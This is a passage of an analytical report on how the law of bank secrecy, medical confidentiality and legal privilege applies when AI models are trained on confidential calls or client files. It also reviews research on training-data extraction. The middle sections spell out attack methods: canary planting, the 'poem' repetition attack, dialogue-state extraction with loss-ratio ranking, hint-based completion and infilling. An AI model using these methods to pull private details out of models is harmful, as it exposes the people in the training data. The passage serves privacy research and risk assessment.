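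Implied consent for direct care is less useful to a bank. It supports passing the mortgage call to the hardship team, much as a doctor passes notes to a nurse. Clinical audit is a fair comparison for managers who check the quality of calls. Neither covers building a new tool, and the Royal Free's reliance on implied consent failed even though its app was meant to treat patients. Bank customers have also had no equivalent of the published health guidance that described the limits of implied consent for years. Under *Turner*, an English bank cannot infer consent from a practice it has not told customers about.

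Hospitals in England and Wales can also use confidential patient information without consent in specific circumstances, under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Royal Free did not use this route. A bank that cannot obtain consent or anonymise its calls has no equivalent process for seeking approval.

| Use | Closest health case | What it suggests for the mortgage call |
|---|---|---|
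| In-house training | Royal Free, if the hospital had tested the app alone | Consent to the service does not cover building a tool; tell customers first or anonymise |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | Royal Free and DeepMind | A well-meant purpose and a contract are not enough if customers would be surprised |
| Vendor's own training | I-MED; the Dayton suit | Defensible only if the risk of identifying callers is very low, which is hard to achieve with transcripts |
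| Leak through output | *Source Informatics*, where privacy was never at risk | The anonymisation defence fails if the output lets a neighbour recognise the family |

The Sharp suit is also a warning for banks that use software to write up calls. If the software automatically adds that the caller agreed to the use of the recording, the bank may have thousands of records of consent that nobody gave.

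Unlike consent, anonymisation can also protect people who never spoke to the bank, such as the caller's husband.

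## Lawyers: client consent before a tool may learn from client information

American lawyers have a more definite rule than doctors on when they need consent. In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) advised that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A lawyer who uses such a tool carelessly may also cause the client to lose legal privilege, a protection that conversations with a bank do not have.

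### Confidentiality and privilege

Suppose the bank starts to repossess the mortgage caller's house and she goes to a lawyer. She tells the lawyer the same story and adds that she knew the mill was closing when she applied for the loan. The lawyer may not reveal this to anyone without a permitted reason. The duty of confidentiality covers almost everything a lawyer learns while acting for a client, much as the *Tournier* duty covers what a bank learns through keeping an account.

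Legal privilege is a rule of evidence that lets the client refuse to disclose confidential communications with her lawyer about legal advice, even if they would help a court reach the right result. Privilege covers less information than the duty of confidentiality but protects it more strongly, because an ordinary court order does not override it. The bank, by contrast, would have to produce her recorded call if a court ordered it to.

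Losing privilege is a separate harm from a leak. In a leak, a model repeats the caller's story and a stranger learns about the dialysis. She can lose privilege even if the model reveals nothing, because a court only has to decide that the communication was not confidential. The bank's lawyers can then demand the record of her legal advice and use her admission against her at trial.

### What Opinion 512 requires

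The committee's Formal Opinion 512 interprets the ABA's model rules of professional conduct. The opinion is not binding, but most states base their own rules on the ABA's. Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may reveal information about a client's case only if the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is implicitly authorized to carry out the work, or a listed exception applies.

The committee was mainly concerned about what it called self-learning tools. The provider of such a tool may store what a lawyer types and use it in a later training run, and the model might then reveal part of it to another user.

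The committee thought this could happen even if only one firm used the tool. A lawyer at the firm might receive an answer that drew on the mortgage caller's case, and pass it to another client or file it in court without knowing where it came from. The answer might also reach a colleague whom the firm had barred from her case, the kind of risk that worried the House of Lords in *Prince Jefri*.

The committee concluded that lawyers need informed consent before entering client information into tools whose output could lead "directly or indirectly" to its disclosure. Because the opinion covers the risk of disclosure, an American law firm that trained a model in-house on client files would probably need consent from every client concerned. An English bank that did the same with customer information would probably not breach its duty of secrecy under *Tournier*, because it would disclose nothing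 to outsiders.

To give informed consent, the client needs the lawyer's best judgment about why to use the tool and how it would help her case. The lawyer must also explain what kinds of information would go into the tool, how likely later users are to gain access to that information, and how others might use it against her. The model rules' definition of informed consent also requires the lawyer to explain the reasonable alternatives, such as doing the work without the tool.

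A general clause in an engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, is not enough consent for a tool to learn from the client's information. A client who agrees to the use of "AI tools" cannot tell from the clause which tool the lawyer will use or whether it will learn from her information, and she signs before she has told the lawyer most of her story. South Korea's privacy commission rejected Scatter Lab's clause on "new service development" for a similar reason.

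### Later opinions and a narrower reading

State bars have mostly followed the ABA. Oregon's 2025 opinion contained nothing new, according to NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025). The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and added advice on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. California is also considering changes to its binding rules. In June 2026, after public comments, a state bar committee raised the proposed threshold for a confidentiality violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026).

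The law professor and former judge Steve Leben thinks many lawyers read Opinion 512 too broadly. He argues in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that the need for consent depends on how the particular tool works, and that a client implicitly authorises her lawyer to use ordinary technology suppliers. In 1999 the ABA accepted unencrypted email for most client matters, although system administrators could read it. Under Comment 18 to Rule 1.6, the cost and difficulty of extra safeguards also help determine whether a lawyer has made reasonable efforts. Leben worries that ethics committees will treat expensive corporate products, which solo practitioners often cannot buy, as the minimum.

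Leben's argument is persuasive for tools that do not learn. A lawyer who enters only what the task needs into a service with a binding promise not to train on it resembles one who stores files with a cloud company. But this argument does not remove the consent requirement for tools that do learn. Texas, North Carolina and Washington have also issued opinions that permit AI with safeguards, and Washington's opinion distinguishes consumer tools from those with contractual assurances of confidentiality.

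### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports outlining his defence strategy and what he might argue about the facts and the law. He also typed in information he had learned from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

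In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan agreed with prosecutors in February 2026 that they could read the documents. He explained that attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to obtain or give legal advice. He found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three.

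Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and answers, train Claude on them and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

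Heppner also lost any privilege over information from his lawyers when he shared it with Claude and Anthropic. A separate protection, the work product doctrine, covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because the lawyers had not requested the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

The provider's terms therefore mattered but did not decide the case. Training was one of several reasons the exchanges were not confidential, and the claim would have failed even if they had been, because Claude is not a lawyer. The ruling does not establish that a no-training contract preserves privilege, or that a provider's right to train always destroys it. Some of the terms are not specific to AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in a memo on the ruling that many organisations' privacy policies allow disclosure to regulators. If such a term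 were enough to end confidentiality, ordinary email could lose it too.

### The case against *Heppner*

The main opposing argument, made by the law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026), is that privilege already covers some conversations with people who are not lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeal court extended it to a client's communications with an accountant if the accountant was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for legal advice. The court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer provides and one the client brings. On this view, a client who uses a chatbot to organise facts for her lawyer should at least have a chance to prove that she needed it.

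Roth and Wexler also reject the idea that training on prompts necessarily ends confidentiality. Privilege requires a client to take reasonable steps to keep a secret, but not to guarantee secrecy. A conversation with an impostor is still privileged if the client reasonably believes the impostor is a lawyer. They do not think the law expects clients to study an online service's small print, and they think a model is unlikely to reveal incriminating details linked to a named client.

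This is a good answer to the part of *Heppner* that relies on the privacy policy. It is weaker on necessity, because few people who already have a lawyer need a chatbot to communicate with that lawyer, and Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might have lost under their test too. Their argument does not undermine Opinion 512, which concerns the same small risk, because a lawyer should ask a client before taking that risk with her secrets, even if she may reasonably take it herself.

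Other courts have protected some exchanges with chatbots. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a civil case in Michigan, the defendants demanded everything about the use of AI by the plaintiff, who was representing herself. The judge refused, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple With Privilege Implications of AI* reports that the court treated her ChatGPT queries and the answers as work product. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper Globes that a Texas court also protected ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute.

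In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal court in Colorado was similarly receptive to work-product protection for a litigant without a lawyer. It also barred both sides from putting confidential material into AI tools unless the provider's contract prohibited training on it and allowed the material to be deleted. The judge acknowledged that this rule excluded most consumer tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

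*Warner* and *Morgan* conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to, because they concern work product rather than attorney-client privilege, and the litigants had no lawyer who could have directed their work. A court has since followed *Heppner* in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, where the partner of someone involved in the case had used AI for legal help. According to New England Biz Law Update (2026), the judge held that neither the queries nor the answers were protected unless a lawyer had directed the work.

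### Client documents in ChatGPT: the English position

In England, the clearest statement comes from *Munir*, a decision of the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber about lawyers who had filed documents with invented case citations. One solicitor also admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. The judges said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. According to EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse* (2026), they added that such conduct might justify a referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and should in any event be reported to the Information Commissioner. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that they regarded closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot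 as free of these risks.

The tribunal's conclusion about breach of confidentiality is easier to accept than its reasoning about the public domain. ChatGPT is not open-source software. English law normally treats information as public when it is generally accessible, which a document on a provider's servers is not. The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that lawyers should read the decision differently because of what actually happens to an uploaded document. The tribunal's remarks were incidental to a case about false citations and do not bind the High Court.

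Other English judges have taken a similar line on public tools. Guidance for judges from October 2025 advises them to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world", according to Carter Camerons' *The Court Gave Privilege and the Court Has Taken Privilege Away*. Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, was more cautious in an April 2026 speech to London solicitors, recorded in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He thought there might be more to say about what happens to information in these systems, but that nobody could assume it stayed confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system could affect the client's privilege.

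He also mentioned a 2013 Supreme Court decision that refused to extend the common-law privilege to tax accountants. An English client who asks a chatbot for legal advice would therefore face much the same obstacle as Heppner, even if the chatbot kept her questions secret.

### The four uses in a law firm

The table assumes that the mortgage caller has told her story to a law firm and signed only a general clause on AI.

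| Use | Professional duty under Opinion 512 | Privilege |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Breach if the model's answers could reveal her information to people working on other cases | Probably unaffected while the information stays in the firm |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | As for in-house training; the firm must also check the vendor's safeguards | Probably survives if the vendor must keep the information secret |
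| Vendor's own training | Breach | In danger in England after *Munir*; disputed in the United States |
| Leak through output | Reasonable precautions are a defence to the leak, but not to the missing consent | In the United States, usually survives a disclosure the client did not authorise |

No rule for doctors or bankers deals as directly with tools that learn from confidential information. HIPAA does not mention model training. Singapore's 2026 guidelines do, but they apply to organisations generally and accept alternatives to consent.

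### Could a bank ask for informed consent?

A lawyer can explain a tool individually to a client whose case they know. A bank with five million customers would need more than 800,000 staff hours, or roughly 500 people working for a year, to spend ten minutes explaining a tool to each of them. But a bank does not need everyone's calls. The banking model from Kasisto and Backbase used fewer than 18,000 examples derived from real conversations. If a bank asked a million callers for consent and only 3 per cent agreed, it would have 30,000 calls.

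It would be best for the bank to ask for consent after the call, because a customer who agrees beforehand does not know that she will talk about her husband's dialysis. The bank could send her the masked transcript, name the vendor and explain that other lenders would use the model. It should also make clear that refusing would not affect her postponed payments. This would come close to the standard in Opinion 512 and be much more specific than the standard terms English banks usually rely on.

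The bank would still lack the lawyer's loyalty to the client. A lawyer must give the client honest advice about the tool, and should advise against it if it is not good for her. The bank wants its customer to agree, and could itself use her words against her, for example to predict which borrowers will default. An honest request for consent would have to mention this, and many people would then refuse.

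Customers with the most painful stories are probably the least likely to agree, so the model would learn mostly from easier calls and might handle a call like hers badly. The bank could fill the gap with invented calls.

Informed consent could therefore work for new calls from customers who choose to take part. It is much less practical for years of stored recordings, because the bank would have to contact customers about conversations they barely remember and could not treat silence as consent.

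## What extraction experiments show about fine-tuned models

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who wants to use an AI tool that learns from its inputs must tell the client how likely later users are to see the client's information. A bank that asked callers for consent to training would have to answer the same question. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a partial answer. Fine-tuned models can repeat private details from their training data, but how much they reveal depends heavily on how the developer trained them and what the person asking already knows.

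### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model can reproduce part of a call without having memorised it, because some details are predictable from general patterns. If a help-line model completes "my husband has started" with "treatment", it may only have learned how such sentences usually end. If it produces "dialysis" when the prompt contains the caller's name, it has probably memorised something.

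Extraction means recovering details from the training data by querying or inspecting the model. Membership inference only judges whether a particular record was in that data. It relies on the model's loss, or prediction error, which is usually lower on text the model trained on than on similar text it did not. Knowing that a record was included can itself reveal a secret. If a bank trained a model only on hardship calls, anyone who could show that a customer's call was in the data would know that she had trouble paying. The Korean chatbot Iruda answered users with stored messages, so neither technique was necessary to obtain them.

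Researchers first demonstrated these risks on general models. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets, called canaries, in training data and measured how easily they could recover them. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2021 he and others recovered hundreds of passages word for word from a language model, some of them rare or sensitive. Later work found that larger models reproduce more of their training data, and that prompting with a longer extract from the original text recovers more of it. Repeated text is also easier to extract, and removing duplicates can substantially reduce the risk, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). In 2023 researchers recovered training data from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly.

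### An attack on a booking assistant

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a bank's help line, an attack on an assistant that helps people reserve restaurants, hotels and trains. At each turn, the model writes a dialogue state, a structured summary of what the customer has asked for so far. The software uses the state to search a database, and the model then writes a reply.

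A dialogue state consists of entries, each with a topic, a field and a value, such as "restaurant, food, Italian". For the mortgage call, the entries might be "hardship, reason, paper mill closed", "hardship, missed payments, one" and "hardship, illness in household, kidney failure".

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MultiWOZ, a public dataset of 8,438 conversations on seven topics. They trained only a small set of additional parameters, which limits memorisation and so made their attack harder. The assistant worked reasonably well, with about 91 per cent of the entries it wrote being correct and about 72 per cent of the entries it should have found being found.

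The assumed attacker in these experiments can send the model any text and see the probability it gives to each possible next token, but cannot see the model's parameters. An ordinary customer has less access, because most chatbots return only text. A vendor's engineer could easily have the attacker's level of access, and some programming interfaces return probabilities to any developer who pays.

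In the version without a hint, the attacker sends only the phrase that opens a dialogue state in the training data, and the model generates a summary of a conversation it was not given. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 of these summaries. With ordinary sampling, 336 different states matched the training data, many of them short and unremarkable.

An attacker does not know which outputs are genuine, so they rank them by membership inference and keep the top 100. With established ranking methods, at best 26 per cent of the whole states on the list and 67 per cent of the single values, such as a name or a time, were genuine.

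The researchers then designed a better ranking, which divides each output's average loss given the preceding text by its average loss alone. Losses of 0.5 and 2.5, for example, give a ratio of 0.2. The model assigns that output a high probability only in context, which suggests memorisation. A common phrase might have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of about 0.83, because the model assigns it a high probability anywhere. This ranking raised the best results without a hint to 42 per cent for whole states and 76 per cent for values.

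In the other version, the attacker has part of a record and asks the model to complete it. The researchers used the opening entries of real training records as hints and recovered thousands of states. In the best case, after ranking, over 70 per cent of the whole states and all of the values were genuine. A neighbour who knew about the mill and the missed payment could try the same thing to learn about the illness. Her hints would be less exact than the researchers' hints, though, which were correct and in the model's format.

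Precision fell as the hint grew and recovered only after about six entries. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how developers usually prepare the data. Developers make a separate training example from each turn and include the whole state so far, so in a ten-turn conversation the first request appears ten times and the last appears once. A caller who mentions her husband's illness at the start would therefore be more exposed than one who mentions it at the end.

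### What the percentages do not measure

The researchers did not try to extract customers' own words because they considered it impossible. The model is trained to produce the state, the system's next action and the reply, and uses the customer's words only as context. Even if the researchers are right, this does little to protect the mortgage caller, because a good summary of her call would contain everything she wanted to keep private.

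The figure of 26 per cent is precision, the share of the attacker's final list that was correct, not the share of customers exposed. If a bank had trained on 100,000 calls and 26 of an attacker's 100 guesses were genuine, those guesses would concern at most 26 calls if each matched only one. A longer list would expose more customers but contain more mistakes. Nobody can calculate from these results how many customers would be affected, and a bank would need that number to ask for consent honestly.

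Some of the matches do not identify anyone, because Zhang and colleagues counted a state as extracted if it matched all or part of any record. For example, "a train on Friday for two people" counts even though it could describe hundreds of travellers. The dataset has only 4,510 distinct values and popular restaurants recur in it, so some correct answers may be good guesses about common bookings. The conversations were also staged, with paid participants playing the customers.

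Precision does affect whether the person who receives an answer believes it. If only a quarter of an assistant's statements about strangers are true, that person has little reason to believe any of them. If 70 per cent are true, a neighbour who already suspects something would probably treat the answer as confirmation.

### Secrets in the question and secrets in the answer

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models memorise details that appear only in their inputs. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, which did not include the patients' names. They then gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a summary and checked whether it supplied the name.

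The fine-tuned model produced a correct name once, as often as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, the number of correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Repeated training runs averaged only about 46 correct answers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, correct answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. On a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model produced any correct names when it chose the most probable token at each step.

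These mostly negative findings support Zhang and colleagues' view that inputs are much safer than outputs, but they do not show that inputs are perfectly safe. The fine-tuned model gave the patients' names noticeably higher probabilities than the original model did, and some other small models repeated more names after training.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a likely reason for the difference. The researchers trained a model with 20 billion parameters on Banking77, a dataset of questions from bank customers, to identify what each customer wanted. They added to some of the examples an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference, which the model also had to include in its answer. The reference appeared in both the question and the answer in one version, while in the other the researchers redacted it from the question.

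They measured the result with a quantity called exposure. They list every possible secret, rank the list by how probable the model finds each one, and calculate

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

Suppose the secret is a nine-digit account number, so there are a billion candidates. If the model ranks the true number first, the exposure is log₂ of a billion, or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. If it ranks the number 1,000th, the exposure is about 19.9 bits, and an attacker who could see the ranking would need at most 1,000 guesses. If the number is in the middle of the list, the exposure is 1 bit, which is what one would expect from a model that had memorised nothing. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses. A high exposure does not mean that the model will output the number when someone asks for it, so the researchers tested that separately.

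The maximum exposure for four-digit codes is 13.3 bits. When the question contained the code, typical exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after the model had trained on the example 64 times. When the researchers had redacted the code from the question, exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. A model can lower its loss by learning to copy the code from the question, but if the code has been redacted there, it can only do so by linking the code to that customer.

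If a bank's software removes "dialysis" from what the caller says but misses it in the agent's reply, "I'm sorry to hear about the dialysis", the model has to produce a word that the caller's masked words don't supply. Masking one side of a call could therefore cause more memorisation than masking neither.

What can be extracted also depends on the kind of model. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in any order, using the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained two such models on pairs of prompts and responses, with the loss covering both. Given only the response, the models reconstructed the whole prompt exactly in 3.4 and 1.8 per cent of short examples. If a bank trained such a model in this way on customer conversations, someone who had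 the agent's reply could sometimes recover what the customer had asked.

### What increases memorisation during fine-tuning

Developers control several of the causes of memorisation. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, changing one factor at a time. Memorisation kept rising after the models had stopped improving on new examples, and levelled off only after roughly ten times as much training. It was also higher with small datasets and with high learning rates, which change the parameters more at each step. Larger models memorised more if training continued too long, but size had no consistent effect if training stopped at the best point.

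Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out examples is lowest. Stopping then prevents much of the memorisation but protects rare details least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random value that the model could only memorise. The model memorised these numbers far more when they were mixed with ordinary examples than when it trained on the 20 alone. The ordinary examples kept the overall loss falling, so training continued and repeated the 20 secrets with each pass.

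A collection of hardship calls probably has the same structure. Most callers have lost a job or had an unexpected bill, and the model learns general patterns from their calls over many passes through the data. Each pass also trains it on the one call about a closed mill and a husband on dialysis.

A Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), found the same conflict in a model that suggests diagnoses. Its accuracy on new patients improved until the seventh pass through the data, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth, so choosing the most accurate version meant accepting some memorisation.

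The evidence on repetition is less consistent than the early studies suggested. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that more repetition increases exposure, but in Szep and colleagues' hospital data, the frequency of a name explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Exposure also depends on the other records in the data. A code that appeared four times had a typical exposure of 3.4 bits when every other planted code also appeared four times, and reached the maximum of 13.3 bits when some of the others appeared more often.

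The effect of timing can depend on the learning rate. Codes that the model saw late in training left the strongest trace when the rate was constant, but the weakest when it fell towards zero. If a bank plants test codes in its calls and finds little exposure, the result is therefore evidence about those codes in that training run, and somewhat weaker evidence about its customers' information.

### How much the attacker already knows

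In several experiments, whether a model leaked depended mainly on what the researchers put in the prompt. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) designed their test around this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names, and the model was trained to reproduce all of the text, much as Dialpad's models were trained on raw call transcripts.

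The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, asked it to write a clinical note and checked whether the note revealed one of six sensitive diagnoses. They scored the results by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients with a diagnosis from those without it. The people in the last column are rough equivalents in the mortgage example.

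| What the prompt contained | Average AUROC | Who might know as much about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | A neighbour |
| The same and the name | 0.57 | A neighbour who knows her name |
| The same and some of the medicines | 0.59 | A relative who helps at home |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | A bank employee who can see the call record |

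When the prompt included appointment details, which contained nothing about the patient's health, 96 per cent of the notes included a passage copied from that patient's records. The score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. When a note disclosed either, it was correct at least 98 per cent of the time. To rule out guesses based on age or sex, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. The two groups scored about the same for the first three kinds of prompt, but with appointment details the patients in the training data scored 0.22 higher.

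This suggests that a neighbour who works at the bank is a greater threat to the mortgage caller than one who doesn't. An employee who types her name, the date of her call and the agent's name into an internal assistant would be giving it much the same kind of prompt as in the experiments.

Ronaghi and colleagues designed the study to be close to a worst case, including only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and leaving all identifiers in the notes. They warn against counting every copied word as a leak, because 36 per cent of the copied text was standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain". Bank calls also contain a lot of standard wording, such as the recording announcement and the script for confirming an address.

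Models fine-tuned for a narrower task can also leak training data. Li and colleagues trained their diagnostic model on 10,000 inpatient records without removing identifiers, then prompted it with the beginning of each record. Its outputs repeated 3,192 pieces of protected health information. More than two-thirds were dates or ages, and 901 were names, which can include those of doctors. The model copied more when the prompt contained more of the record.

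The researchers also read 200 of the outputs themselves and found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the standard American definition of protected health information, including 34 about patients' relatives. They found another 30 items that fall within the definition but that their detection software had missed.

Wang and Asokan trained two diffusion models on 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, then tested what an attacker with redacted copies could recover. They gave the models passages in which only an email address or phone number was missing. One model, LLaDA, filled in 40.5 per cent of the addresses and 28.9 per cent of the phone numbers exactly, up from 1.4 and 0.3 per cent before the training. The other, Dream, recovered 10.8 per cent of the addresses and 35.8 per cent of the phone numbers.

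These figures are recall, the share of hidden items that were extracted, so they are closer to the share of people exposed than the precision in the booking experiment is. Some of the gain in addresses may come from the model learning Enron's format, which would let it build an address from a name in the message. That explanation works less well for phone numbers.

Llama 2, an ordinary left-to-right model, leaked about as much after the same training. It recovered 35.9 per cent of the addresses from the preceding text alone, and about 50 per cent when the researchers also used the following text to choose among its guesses. Training LLaDA further on unrelated instructions reduced its recovery of addresses but had little effect on phone numbers, so a bank can't assume that later training will erase old calls.

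If a bank trains a model on original transcripts and later releases masked versions, for example in a lawsuit, anybody with the masked versions and access to the model could use it to fill in the gaps. Training on the masked versions instead would prevent this. Developers can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model.

### When a model counts as anonymous

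In the European Union, evidence from extraction experiments helps to decide whether data protection law applies to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, set out the test in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

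Regulators must judge each model individually and consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In a later presentation for the public, EDPB (2025) described the threshold as "very unlikely".

The clinical model built by Ronaghi and colleagues would fail the test. Its results were close to guessing when the prompt contained only facts that a stranger could find, but extraction worked better with details from an appointment letter, which a relative or billing clerk could ordinarily see. The pathology model from Szep and colleagues is more likely to pass on names alone, but the test covers every kind of personal data. The booking assistant is harder to judge because the attack needed probabilities that ordinary users do not receive, but the test also covers the vendor's own engineers, who would have them.

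A bank that wanted to rely on the opinion would have to test its model using what real people, including its employees, know. Planted codes would be useful but insufficient, because the results depend so much on how the bank inserts them.

If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR covers storing and using it, and a vendor that licenses it to other lenders passes on personal data with every copy. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, but still applied to training it. The opinion does not bind British regulators. It also does not directly affect bank secrecy, because an English bank that gave a vendor identifiable calls without permission has already disclosed them, however little the finished model retains.

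### Whether a model contains its training data

Courts have begun to consider a similar question in copyright cases. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, arguing that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

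TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the Munich Regional Court found infringement in the model as well as in its outputs. On this view, a model that can reproduce the lyrics already contains a copy of them, even if nobody asks for them. The German exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements.

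A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. The court disagreed because the model's parameters do not store those photographs. The two courts applied different statutes and had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the chatbot had reproduced almost unchanged.

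Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and MME (2026) thinks the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case, then pending before that court, that raises related questions. Getty obtained permission to appeal in London. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich decision mistakes training for copying.

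Neither case involved secrets, but the courts' disagreement matters for confidentiality when a trained model is passed to another company. Suppose a vendor tunes a model on the mortgage call and then licenses it to another lender. On the Munich reasoning, a model that has memorised the call contains it, so the vendor has arguably passed on the caller's information by licensing the model. On the London reasoning, the other lender receives nothing confidential until the model produces it. The words "in any way" in Singapore's secrecy law would fit the Munich reasoning. In Switzerland, a bank could argue that disclosure is complete only when an outsider learns the secret.

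Even a court that followed the Munich ruling would need proof that the model had memorised this particular call. That is probably harder to show than for song lyrics, which appear on thousands of websites, because the caller told her story only once. She would probably need a court order to get the test run, since the bank or its vendor has the model, the transcript and the probabilities it requires, and she has only an answer that somebody received from a chatbot.

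## Safeguards: vendor terms, data preparation and model design

A customer can rarely prove that a model has memorised her call, so her protection depends mostly on what the bank does beforehand. If the mortgage bank wants a better assistant for its hardship line, it must decide whether to train on calls at all, how to prepare them, which training method to use, who may query the model and what to require of a vendor. These decisions address different legal problems. For example, a training method that stops the model from repeating the mortgage call does not give the bank permission to send the call to a vendor.

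### Answering from documents

The bank can avoid training a model on customer conversations by giving an existing model a searchable store of the bank's rules on arrears, fees and postponed payments. The model can then help a borrower who has lost her job without having been trained on earlier borrowers' calls. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) includes this kind of retrieval among its controls, mainly because answers drawn from trusted sources contain less made-up information.

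Adding old calls to the store as examples of good service brings back the confidentiality problem, because the assistant could quote one customer to another, as the Korean chatbot Iruda did. The software therefore has to check who is asking before it searches, and pass the model only what that person may see. Instructing the model to keep other customers' calls secret is not enough, because a persistent user may get it to repeat text it has already received. With this check, the agent handling the caller's arrears could retrieve her earlier calls, but a colleague who lives on her street could not.

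Good access checks on a store largely prevent leaks, but a vendor that hosts the model still receives every prompt, including what the current caller has just said about her husband. An English bank needs terms that allow this disclosure, and a Singapore bank must fit it within the outsourcing exception.

### Invented conversations

If documents and better instructions do not produce good enough replies, the bank can train on synthetic conversations, which staff or a model can write from the bank's own policies. This neither discloses nor uses customers' confidential information.

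Invented calls are less realistic than real ones. Invented callers tend to state their problem clearly, while a real customer may mention being on dialysis halfway through a complaint about bus times. The bank can make invented calls more realistic by counting the reasons customers call. If 40 per cent of real hardship calls follow a job loss, 40 per cent of the invented ones can too. These totals don't identify anyone as long as the categories are large.

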